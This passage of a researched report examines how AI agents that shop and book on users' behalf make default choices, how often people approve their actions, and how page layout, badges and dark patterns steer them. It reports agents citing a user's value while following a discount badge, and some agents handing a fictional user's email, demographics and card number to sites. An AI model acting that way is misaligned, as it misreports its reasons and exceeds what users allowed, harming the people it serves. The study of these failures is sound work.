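| Grok Bot | Own cloud computer, connected apps, saved logins and bank cards | Most actions, including requested emails and filling in a saved card | Actions that Auto Review holds back, "ask first" rules, unrequested emails |

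### How often people still approve actions

The best figures on approval come from coding agents. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The Auto-review agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

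A person therefore saw three actions in 10,000. OpenAI gives these numbers as an illustration and notes that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox's setup. A tighter sandbox would send more actions to the reviewer.

Before auto mode became the default in Claude Code, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, according to figures Anthropic published. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command, and rejecting it wastes less effort because the agent hasn't done the work yet.

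Many users had also turned off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were broad. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, because they allowed any program in a language such as Python. About 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts bypassed.

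Anthropic released these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts, so it had a reason to choose numbers that make manual approval look bad. The settings are still good evidence of what people did, because people write rules to skip prompts deliberately. The 97% is harder to interpret because most commands are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

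*AI Coding Agent Permissions* (CodeReport Global, 2026), a small survey of 203 users of coding agents, is consistent with the evidence from the settings. Of those who said they carefully checked all or nearly all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often let some type of action through without looking at it closely. They read the finished code, which they would have to live with, but paid less attention to the commands the agent ran along the way. The answers are self-reported, and people may well overstate how carefully they review code.

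All of this describes people who write software. Someone who gets one prompt a week, for a $289 flight, will probably read it more carefully than a programmer reads her fortieth prompt of the day, but may know less about what could go wrong. Far fewer people have let an agent buy something than have asked one for advice. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, but dots come only with paid plans, and Wallet comes with only two of those plans in the United States.

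### What still waits for the user

Consumer products most often stop at payment, although Grok Bot is already an exception when it has a saved card. Banks and websites impose some other stops, which would remain even if xAI removed Grok Bot's own approval prompts. Grok Bot hands the computer over to the user if a bank wants to verify a card payment, or if a website requires a passkey (a login tied to the user's device) or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors).

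An assistant can often send a message that the user requested without asking again. Grok Bot, however, holds unrequested emails from its own address as drafts, and the dot in OpenAI's invoice example waited for approval. Assistants no longer need approval to read from an account once the user has connected it. They mostly don't need approval for commands and file edits either, provided that these stay in a sandbox or pass an automatic check.

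Suppose the traveller gives the flight request to a dot and to a Grok Bot with a saved card, and the airline accepts both agents. Each can make the early choices, from the travel site to the fare conditions, without asking. The dot then shows her the ticket and the total and waits for her fingerprint, but Grok Bot may buy the ticket and tell her afterwards. If Grok Bot stops to ask, its prompt may warn that the action can't be undone.

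Neither product's published rules specifically require approval for the choice of travel site or the sort order. An "ask first" rule could cover these choices, but the traveller would have to think of it in advance. The automatic checks don't help much either. Grok Bot's Auto Review takes into account what the user asked for in her own messages, and Claude's check tests whether an action fits her intent. Either could flag a ticket to the wrong city, but a flight with a stop in Denver fits the request "book me a flight to Los Angeles on Friday."

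## What values do models show when a task names none?

The most direct measurements of models' default choices come from Arunasalam and colleagues, who gave the same 30 everyday tasks to six models and 100 people. The models had strong defaults, which often differed from what most people chose and from one model to the next. But all six models date from 2024 or earlier, and they only gave written answers, without buying anything.

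### Thirty tasks, six models and 100 people

The researchers searched news articles, academic papers and 500 Reddit threads for things people ask AI assistants to do. They drafted more than 50 realistic tasks and kept 30, including shopping, travel, editing, budgeting and a few programming jobs. They expected each task to bring out a particular value, such as environmentalism, privacy or community, without the user asking for it.

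In August and September 2024, the researchers ran every task 100 times on each model, clearing the history between runs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Also in September, 100 US adults did the same tasks in an online survey, which took about an hour and paid $10.

For each task, the researchers first tested whether all seven groups (the six models and the people) could plausibly have the same distribution of answers. They then compared the groups in pairs. For choices between categories, such as two shops, they used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For numbers, such as tips, they ranked all the answers together and tested whether one group's answers tended to be higher. With 21 pairs for each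 of 30 tasks, there were 630 comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance, so they applied a standard correction for running many tests.

There were differences among the seven groups (six models and people) on every task. All six models differed from people on 21 of the 30 tasks, and at least two models differed from each other on 27. On seven tasks, every model differed from every other. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 came closest to people, each showing no significant difference from them on four tasks, while Claude differed from people on all 30.

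These counts make the gap look larger than it is, so the results for individual tasks are more informative. A statistically significant difference can be small. Gemini's average tip was 18.9% and people's was 19.1%, but Gemini still counted as different, probably because people's tips varied much more. The counts also compare 100 runs of one model to 100 people. One person with firm habits who did each task 100 times would also differ significantly from the group on most tasks.

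### What the models chose

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a fruit basket at a farmers' market for $50 or a chain store for $45 | 76% chose the market | Claude 100%, the other five at most 5% |
| Choose a flight from New York to Los Angeles, where the cleanest costs extra | 28% chose the cleanest | Claude and Llama 3.1 about 50%, GPT models up to 17%, Gemini and Llama 2 never |
| Buy batteries for $15 from a shop that doesn't sell customer data or $12.50 from one that does | 70% chose the private shop | All six 100% |
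| Add a tip to a $320 restaurant bill | 19.1% on average | From 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini) |
| Split ten students into two study groups | Average scores 6.2 points apart | GPT-4o 4.6 points, the others 17.2 to 28.0 |
| Make a chief executive's holiday email, which quotes the Quran, more professional | 46% kept the quotation | GPT and Llama models always or nearly always, Claude 27%, Gemini never |
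| Recommend transport from New York to Boston | 60% said train | All six 100% |

These models are all hard to describe as either frugal or generous. Five of them almost never paid $5 extra for the farmers' market, an 11% premium, but always paid $2.50 extra for privacy, a 20% premium. Claude always chose the market at $50, but no model chose it in a pilot that raised the price to $55. Claude's default therefore looks more like a willingness to pay a little extra for local shops than a commitment to them.

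Some defaults would affect people other than the user. GPT-3.5's average tip would give the restaurant's staff over $30 less than the survey's average tip. In the study group task, the user asked only for two groups of five. Most models separated the strong students from the weak ones, while GPT-4o and most people mixed them.

In the email task, the chief executive ended a Fourth of July message to the whole company with a line from the Quran. When the researchers swapped in quotations from other religions, Claude's treatment of them changed sharply. An assistant that edits and sends such an email without review would decide how much religion the chief executive shows at work, and it might decide differently for a Christian than for a Muslim.

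Even a model's formatting preferences can matter. When asked to standardise a list of dates in mixed formats, 70% of the Americans put the month first, but both GPT models and Claude preferred to put the day first. If an assistant entered 8 December day first on an American airline's form, the date could be read as 12 August.

The models rarely asked what the user wanted. GPT-4o and Gemini occasionally did, about the tip or the user's interest in shares.

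### How much the test itself shaped the answers

In April 2025 the researchers repeated a few tasks with changes. Rewording the prompt three ways made little difference to most results. Telling the models that the user was in the United States raised tips slightly, and telling them the user was in Japan lowered tips slightly. The models still added a tip for users in Japan, where people consider tipping rude.

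The order of the options mattered far more. All six models' choices changed substantially when the researchers rearranged the options, although no order brought them close to people's choices. In the original prompts, the farmers' market, the cleanest flight and the privacy-protecting shop were all option A. A habit of picking the first option could account for part of the results, but not all of them, since five models took option A for the batteries and rejected it for the fruit basket. On a travel website, such a habit would let the airline or the search engine influence the purchase by how it ordered the flights.

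The battery prompt also described one shop as "more privacy-protective", which comes close to naming the value. A real checkout page is unlikely to say that a shop protects its customers' data less well than another. The models' unanimous choice of the private shop may therefore reflect the explicit label, and they might choose differently if they had to find the same fact in a privacy policy.

Finally, some of the prompts, including the flight task, allowed only a single letter as an answer. In ordinary conversation, models often avoid choosing for the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested several assistants on 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as term or whole life insurance. With nothing relevant in memory, the assistants made the choice without laying out the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. When the researchers planted a preference in the memory, DeepSeek's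 model did so in 95% of answers and Gemini in 80%. Even when the stored preference was for short answers, Gemini did so in 38%.

Requiring a single-letter answer is unrealistic for a chat but fairly realistic for an unattended booking, where an agent can't just reply that the choice depends on the user's priorities. It has to pick a ticket or stop and ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that every model it tested stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task with tools than when only judging whether a proposed action needed permission.

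### Newer models

By the time Arunasalam and colleagues presented the audit in November 2025, newer models had replaced most of the six. The closest studies of the newer models use different tasks, so they can't show whether Claude, for example, would still pay extra for the farmers' market. They give some idea of whether models' defaults have converged.

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put questions about the environment from a German national survey to 31 models. Nineteen scored higher than the average German on both concern about the environment and beliefs about it, and four scored lower on both. Twenty-two fell within the range that covers about two-thirds of the survey's respondents, so most were not extreme. The researchers found no clear pattern by country or size of model. However, models' answers shifted towards the views that might be expected of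 the user when the prompt began with a line such as "I am a CFO". The same assistant might therefore lean greener for one customer than for another because of the job titles in their profiles.

Researchers also asked models what a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost, and most answered between €50 and €200. In the audit, the cleanest flight emitted 40 kg less than the cheapest and cost at least $20 more. At the prices most models gave, that saving is worth at most €8, so a model that applied its own stated price would not buy the greener ticket. The two studies can't show that any one model is inconsistent in this way, but a high score on an environmental questionnaire is weak evidence about which flight a model will buy.

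Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, looked at a wider range of values. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on subjects such as jobs, money and family, and had two models write actions that each expressed one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. Ten models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then chose from four of these actions at a time. The researchers counted how often each model's choices expressed each value. For every pair of models, the correlation between these counts was at least 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

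This result and the audit's finding that models differed from each other on 27 of 30 tasks can both be right. Huang and colleagues compared totals over thousands of choices, and two models with the same totals can still choose different flights. All the models may also have favoured whichever action sounded most sensible, whatever value it expressed. The result shows that models share broad priorities, but a traveller who changes assistants may still get different bookings.

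Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) came closer to real use in *Agent-ValueBench* by having models act. They built 394 simulated software environments and 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict but neither is named. Another model scored what each agent did. The 14 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, again tended to rank values similarly. In one set of 14 values, ten of the models put loyalty to family or group first or second, and all of them put privacy last or second to last. "Privacy" in that set means having time alone, so the ranking is weak evidence of how an assistant would handle tracking cookies or a saved bank card.

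The models still differed on values that matter when booking a flight. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4 scored 7.1 on concern for the environment, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 4.4. A company that switches its assistant to a cheaper model from the same family could unintentionally change which flights it books for customers.

The software around the model also mattered. Dong and colleagues ran three of the models in different harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and run it in a loop), including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In about three-quarters of 93 comparisons, the same model's score for the same value varied by more than one point between harnesses. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, conformity ranked seventh out of ten values in a basic harness and second in OpenClaw. Some of this variation may be noise, because the 4,335 tasks cover 332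 values, with only about 26 tasks for each. But if even half of the variation is real, testing a model by itself won't reveal the defaults of the product that contains it.

### What models say they value and what they choose

Asking an assistant about its defaults may not reveal how it will act. Economists have long distinguished between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, and *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found substantial gaps between the two in six models. The size of the gap depended on the value, the culture and the topic.

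Huang and colleagues also gave their models a standard questionnaire, which asks how much the respondent resembles a person in a short description. The models' scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the values in their choices. For people, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.41.

The answers researchers allow can change this result a great deal. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare values in the abstract and then choose in concrete dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side both times, Llama 3.1's two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because the weak preferences dropped out. When they could also answer that way in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because so few definite choices remained.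 Some of the apparent gap between the values models state and the choices they make therefore comes from guessing when they have no stable preference. This still affects the traveller, because the assistant may buy a ticket based on such a guess.

Asking a model to think first doesn't close the gap between its stated values and its behavior. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values models stated with the dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios, and the two still differed when the models reasoned explicitly about values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening during the reasoning. Gebreegziabher and colleagues similarly found that agents on websites sometimes named a value in their reasoning and then picked whatever was easiest to justify, as the next section describes.

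Most of these studies treat a written answer as the model's choice. Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out with tools, and got very different value profiles. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found a large gap in competence too. It tested agents running on DeepSeek and GLM models on 100 cases. Given all the evidence and a proposed action, the agents correctly judged whether the action was allowed 95% to 99% of the time. When they had to find the evidence and act themselves, they scored only 28% to 52% on the same cases. The second task is harder, which may explain part of the drop, so the comparison doesn't isolate whether agents follow their own judgment. It is still a good reason not to assume that the audit's percentages would be the same for an agent that books flights.

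### Why matching the population doesn't serve the traveller

Arunasalam and colleagues argue that an assistant wouldn't be perfectly aligned even if it chose the cleanest flight exactly as often as people do and so looked perfectly aligned in the audit's statistical tests. If 60% of people would pick a greener product, they write, an assistant should find out what its own user picks rather than choose the greener product with 60% probability.

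In the flight task, an assistant can match the population's overall preferences and still choose badly for many users. Of 1,000 travellers, 280 want the cleanest flight and 720 would rather save money. An assistant that picks the cleanest flight at random 28% of the time buys 280 of those tickets on average, but only about 78 go to people who want them. The other 202 go to people who would rather save money, and 202 people who want the cleanest flight don't get it. The assistant is wrong for about 40% of users (2 × 0.28 × 0.72), compared with 28% for one that never picks the cleanest flight.

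The same holds for any choice between two options. If a share *p* of users wants the first option, random matching is wrong for 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them. Giving everyone the more popular option is wrong for *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. Random matching never does better, and it ties only when users are evenly split or unanimous.

By this measure, some of the models that failed the audit's test did well. All six always recommended the train to Boston, which suits the 60% of people who would take it. A model that copied people's mix of trains, planes, cars and buses would have passed the test but suited only 43%. On the fruit basket, Claude's fixed choice suits 76% of people, while the other five models' choices suit about a quarter. The audit shows that the models choose differently from a crowd, but it doesn't show how many users they would disappoint.

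Still, even the most popular defaults disappoint many people once a task involves several choices. If people's choices of flight, batteries and fruit basket are independent, an assistant that always picks the popular option gets all three right for 38% of users, compared with 22% for random matching. People in the audit agreed little on the tasks with categories, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

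In Huang and colleagues' study, the models' choices matched the average person's almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. But the 47 people in the study differed widely. Some pairs had nearly opposite priorities, with correlations as low as −0.79, so no single default can suit both people.

Matching a population, which researchers call distributional pluralism, does make sense for some purposes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) recommends it for creative work such as stories and images, where a system that always gives the most popular answer soon becomes repetitive. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which describes the idea in general terms, warns that its randomness is unwelcome when a model's behaviour needs tight control. A model that spends someone's money surely needs such control.

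A better argument for random matching concerns the whole market. If every assistant takes the popular option, airlines will stop seeing the 28% of demand that is for cleaner flights, and they may stop offering them. Random matching would preserve that demand, but it would make some travellers who don't care about cleaner flights pay for them. An assistant that knew which travellers cared would preserve the demand without that problem.

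### Are people's own choices a good standard?

Participants in the audit were spending imaginary money, and many could probably tell which answer looked virtuous. Those who chose the cleanest flight were paying the equivalent of at least $500 per tonne of carbon dioxide, well above the €300 that Germany's environment agency uses as the cost of the damage. Fewer might have chosen it with their own money. Random matching would still be a poor method. If the true share were 15%, it would be wrong for about 26% of travellers, while never picking the cleanest flight would be wrong for 15%.

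People are also inconsistent. When Huang and colleagues repeated a few questions within the same survey and reordered the options, participants gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. The survey was long and each question had four options, so people may be more consistent when choosing flights. But an assistant can't predict a person's choices much more accurately than the person repeats them, and developers shouldn't treat one past booking as a settled preference.

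Sometimes the user has not yet formed a preference for the agent to match. Someone who has never thought about flight emissions may have no preference about them until she sees that the cleaner flight costs $20 more. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. In one of its simulated shopping conversations, the customer had no fixed preference about sleeves or colour, and GPT-5.2 searched without specifying either.

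People may not be good judges of which assistant suits them. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants could delegate to an AI agent that had learned from their choices or to one that followed their written instructions. Among participants for whom one agent was a better match, 56% picked that agent, which is not statistically different from chance.

A more serious objection concerns choices that affect other people. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a population's answers can reflect existing inequalities, and that somebody has to decide which population counts. Several of the audit's tasks involve such choices, such as picking scholarship winners from a list that gives each applicant's race. In these tasks, neither the average answer nor the user's preference is enough to decide what the assistant should do. A stop in Denver, by contrast,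 affects almost only the traveller.

Tasks also leave open some details that aren't matters of taste. For example, a traveller who uses a wheelchair needs an accessible seat. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests with unstated requirements, such as accessibility needs or privacy limits, that an agent could discover by looking around. The best model met them in 48.3% of scenarios.

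These objections don't make the model's default a better standard than the traveller's choice. Her choices may be inconsistent, but the model's can also change when someone reorders the list, and she is the one who pays and flies. The harder problem is that an assistant can misread her preferences. In an example from *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), an agent with access to a user's inbox found three emails about finance, inferred that the user would pay more for a seat, and recommended a $601 business-class ticket when a $91 ticket was available.

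## What do agents choose when they operate the website themselves?

Arunasalam and colleagues asked models to choose between a few options in a written question. A shopping or travel site shows an agent dozens of options in an order set by the site, along with discount labels, star ratings, pre-ticked boxes and a cookie banner. The agent also has to decide when to stop looking. When agents operate the pages themselves, labels and layout change many of their choices, and sometimes lead them to choose against a value the user stated.

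### Errands on six copied websites

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built six sites modelled on Amazon, Google Flights, Yelp, Avis, Airbnb and Zillow. They gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk, renting a car for a weekend and booking a flight from Chicago to Los Angeles. Three ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 respectively, and controlled the browser through an open-source tool called Browser Use. The fourth was OpenAI's Operator.

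Some instructions described a user named Sarah who held one of six values, including frugality, tradition and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Others gave her one of six preferences, such as vegan food, luxury or saving money. Baseline instructions contained only the task. After the researchers dropped runs in which the agent never reached the final page, 427 remained: 220 with a value, 152 with a preference and 55 with neither.

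Without guidance, agents took the fewest steps and tended to buy cheap products. On average, the milk they chose was at the 28th percentile of available prices, the headphones at the 9th and the shoes at the 42nd. In their written reasoning, the agents cited discounts and affordability, or good ratings when price didn't clearly favor one product. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call these defaults frugality and conformity.

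The evidence for these defaults is thin. Fifty-five runs is about one per pairing of agent and task, so the price figures probably come from around a dozen purchases. But the preference for low prices fits the written audit, where most models chose the cheaper fruit basket.

Stated values changed what agents chose. Agents picked organic products when the value was universalism and looked for family-owned cafés when it was tradition. When choosing one flight, GPT-4o filtered for shorter journeys, looked at the connections and compared alternatives. Agents acted more literally on stated preferences than on values. When told that Sarah wanted to save money, GPT-4o searched for "discount headphones", applied a price filter and picked a pair.

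### When the badge wins

Six of the 14 tasks had badges on some products, marking discounts, bestsellers or popular choices. On these tasks, agents that had been given a value stopped looking much sooner:

| Agent | Average steps without badges | Average steps with badges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 2.60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.36 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.36 | 3.14 |
| Operator | 4.62 | 3.83 |

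When the instructions gave a preference instead of a value, Operator went from 4.86 steps to 3.50, a drop that was not statistically significant. Relative to the spread of the data, the drop was about as large as Claude's, which was significant. Operator probably had too few runs for a reliable answer, so badges may still have affected it.

The comparison has another weakness, because the badges appeared on only some tasks. Buying milk takes fewer steps than renting a car, with or without a badge. The researchers still found an effect after adjusting for the type of task, but comparing the same task with and without badges would have been a better test.

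Stopping early isn't necessarily bad if the first product suits the user, but the first product often didn't. When Sarah, who valued frugality, wanted headphones, agents consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge and called it the frugal choice, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues use the term "rationalisation" for cases where an agent cites the user's value in its reasoning, then follows a generic cue such as a discount. In one run, an agent said it would look for a long-established café, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Agents shopping for an innovative milk sometimes reasoned that organic milk counted as innovative.

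A traveller who asked for a low-emission flight could therefore get a ticket that the agent picked for its "Deal" label, along with a report that mentions emissions. She would have to compare the flights herself to notice. The agent's written reasoning doesn't establish why it picked the ticket, since it contains only what the model put into words.

Runs that matched the stated value took 1.77 more steps on average than runs that contradicted it, so making agents search for longer might help. The relationship is weak, though. The paper reports that it accounts for 13% of the variation in step counts, but the test statistic beside that figure implies about 3%. Harder searches may also take more steps for other reasons.

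### Position, price, ratings and advertising

Randomly rearranging a page gives much firmer evidence about what influences an agent's choices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. In the prompt, they asked for a good product for "a typical person" and gave no other requirements.

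For each kind of product, the researchers generated 500 pages with the products in random order, random badges, and small random changes to prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They fitted a standard choice model, in which every product has a score *U* and the probability of choosing product *j* is exp(*Uⱼ*) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products. Each feature of a product raises or lowers its score.

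For Claude, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. That would raise a 10% chance of purchase to 24%. The table shows the same calculation for other changes. The researchers report the rows for badges and ratings, and the rows for position and price are calculated from their estimates.

| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
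|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models bought products tagged as sponsored slightly less often than identical products without the tag. But sellers pay for advertising partly to get a better position. If the advertisement also moves the product from the bottom row to the top, its chance of being bought rises from 10% to about 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1. With Gemini, the effect of the tag nearly cancels the effect of the better position.

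The models also favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. No position was best for every agent, so a site using placement to promote a product would need to know which agent was visiting.

Agents sometimes missed an option that was plainly better. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than seven otherwise identical ones, Claude failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. They made fewer mistakes when the difference was larger.

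Models also differed in which brands they bought. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models. The watches also differed in price, ratings and description, so this doesn't prove a brand preference. Rewriting a product's description to appeal to agents raised its share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The change was not significant in three-quarters of cases, but in one it was almost 24 points.

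Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so a user could get a different product from the same page without changing anything.

The order of the options still matters when an agent uses an API. When Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain ranked list of product data and no images, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini favoured the third. In the flight search described earlier, the assistant's sort order could therefore affect the choice twice, because it determines which five flights the model receives and which of them comes first.

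The order in which offers arrive also affects what agents choose. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. All the models they tested had a severe bias towards the first offer, which gave a fast reply an advantage of 10 to 30 times over a better one.

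### Ticked boxes and newer models

The models in these experiments are now more than a year old. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested six newer ones: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. The agents shopped in a simulated grocery store for a meal with friends and chose between two products in each of six categories, such as bread, milk and tomatoes.

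In one version of the store, one product in each pair was already selected. In another, one product was labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. A third version had neither. In each version, the target was one product for half the agents and the other product for the rest. A preference for one of the breads therefore cancels out, and agents should choose the target 50% of the time unless the page affects their choice.

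Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, repeated the experiment in November with decision models, which choose from a list of options without writing text. They are much cheaper and faster than language models. A shopping trip took 5.8 seconds on average and cost about a tenth of a cent.

| Type of agent | No nudge | Product already selected | Satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|---|
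| Language models, reasoning off | 50% | 92% | 96% |
| Language models, high reasoning | about 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Three decision models | 47–49% | 97.5–99.9% | 75–96% |

On average, more reasoning made language models less likely to keep a preselected product and slightly more likely to follow the label, but models differed widely. High reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of keeping the preselected product from 84% to 48%, the rate expected by chance. The comparison with decision models is approximate because the task wording differed slightly between the two studies.

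Following the satisfaction label may have been sensible, because the user had asked the agent to pick its "preferred product" without giving any preferences, and the label was one of the few useful pieces of information on the page. A preselected box is much weaker evidence of quality. The agents didn't have to give up anything the user had asked for in either case, so the results don't show that an agent would buy meat for a vegan user because the shop had preselected it.

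Airlines can use the same technique by preselecting travel insurance. An agent might be more likely to untick that box than to swap one loaf for another, because insurance adds to the price. But if it leaves the box ticked, the traveller pays for something she didn't ask for.

### How much a seller's claim is worth

The two products in each pair were so similar that the 98% rate doesn't measure how strong the label's effect is. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the strength of such claims in money. They showed models two matched products and added a sentence to one, such as "Recommended by audio experts." They raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller.

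When prices were equal, six of the claims and labels tested on GPT-4o each led it to choose the product carrying them at least 95% of the time. Their effect was worth between 1.6% of the price, for "Only a few left in stock", and 21.4%, for a claim that the product was the number one bestseller, chosen by over 100,000 customers.

The expert recommendation offset a price increase of 19.8% for GPT-4o, 14% for Llama 3.3 and only 1.6% for Claude Sonnet. Claude still usually preferred the recommended headphones at equal prices, but switched as soon as they cost a little more. A model that barely reacts to price will produce a high figure even for a weak claim, so the figures depend on both the model's default trust in sellers and its default sensitivity to price.

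An endorsement worth 19.8% of the price would let an airline charge about $39 more for a $199 ticket. This is only an illustration, because Buecheler and colleagues tested headphones and coffee machines, and their models read two short descriptions instead of browsing a shop. GPT-4o is also much older than the models in the grocery experiment. Despite these differences, a claim's success rate at equal prices is probably still a poor guide to how much it could cost the user.

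### Pages designed to mislead

Some pages go beyond badges and use manipulative designs, often called dark patterns, to get people to do things they didn't intend. A shop might add a warranty to the basket automatically, or show a large "Accept All Cookies" button and hide the option to refuse behind several clicks. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission and its international partners found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined.

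Ersoy and colleagues built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 manipulative designs that they could switch on or off. They ran six agents through 88 combinations of task and design, three times each. When they switched on a single design, it worked on the agents 41% of the time.

The more capable agents were usually the easier ones to manipulate. Skyvern fell for the designs 72% of the time and Browser Use 69%, compared with 12% for Agent-E and 15% for WebArena. Part of the reason is that weak agents often got stuck before they reached the trap. But that isn't the whole explanation, as the runs in which each agent finished its task show:

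| Agent | Finished the task | Fell for the design, among finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 60% | 77% |
| Skyvern | 56% | 72% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 64% |
| Agent-E | 30% | 28% |
| WebArena | 23% | 22% |

These shares come from the study's breakdown of outcomes. The weaker agents may have finished mainly the easier tasks, so the comparison is still imperfect. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that Browser Use and Skyvern prioritize finishing the task. Both often complied with pop-ups and other obstacles, and clicking "accept" is usually the quickest way past a pop-up.

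Browser Use finished the task without falling for the design in 14% of runs, compared with 22% for Agent-E. A user who sees only whether the task succeeded would still prefer Browser Use.

Warnings helped only partly. The most effective prompts, which gave step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular design, reduced the agents' susceptibility by about 32% on average. A traveller can't write such instructions for a design she doesn't know about. These designs contain no hidden commands and appear on the same pages that people see, so they differ from prompt injection, which the next section covers.

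### Cookie banners and personal details

Accepting tracking cookies and handing over an email address are also default choices. Some people refuse all tracking, while others would give a shop their email for a discount. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) studied how eight commercial agents make these choices. They asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes on a test site that linked to product pages on other sites.

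One product page had a cookie banner with buttons that made it equally easy to accept or refuse all cookies. In the mildest version, the agent could read the page without touching the banner. In another, the banner covered the content. In the strictest, the price appeared only after the agent responded to the banner.

| Agent | Banner beside the content | Banner over the content | Price hidden until an answer |
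|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Refused | Closed it | Accepted |
| Claude for Chrome | Ignored it | Refused | Refused |
| ChatGPT Agent | Bypassed it | Closed it | Accepted |
| Perplexity's Comet | Blocked it | Blocked it | Blocked it |
| Amazon's Nova Act | Ignored it | Accepted | Accepted |
| Google's Project Mariner | Notified the user | Notified the user | Notified the user |
| Director | Closed it | Bypassed it | Refused |
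| Browser Use with Chrome | Ignored it | Bypassed it | Accepted |
| Browser Use with Chromium | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Refusing would have revealed the price just as quickly, so the agents that accepted gained nothing for the user. Only Project Mariner involved the user in the decision.

To test whether the agents would disclose personal information, the researchers gave them a fictional woman's details through earlier messages, saved memories, connected email accounts and other channels. Some shoe pages showed the price but offered a discount in return for personal information, while others hid the price until the agent filled in a form.

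Claude Computer Use and Director gave away the user's email address, postcode, login details, age, gender, sexual orientation and race, even on pages that already showed the price. Director also entered her credit card number. Claude for Chrome disclosed only her age and postcode, and only on pages that hid the price. Other agents mostly entered made-up details, such as "test@example.com", or reported that they couldn't get the price.

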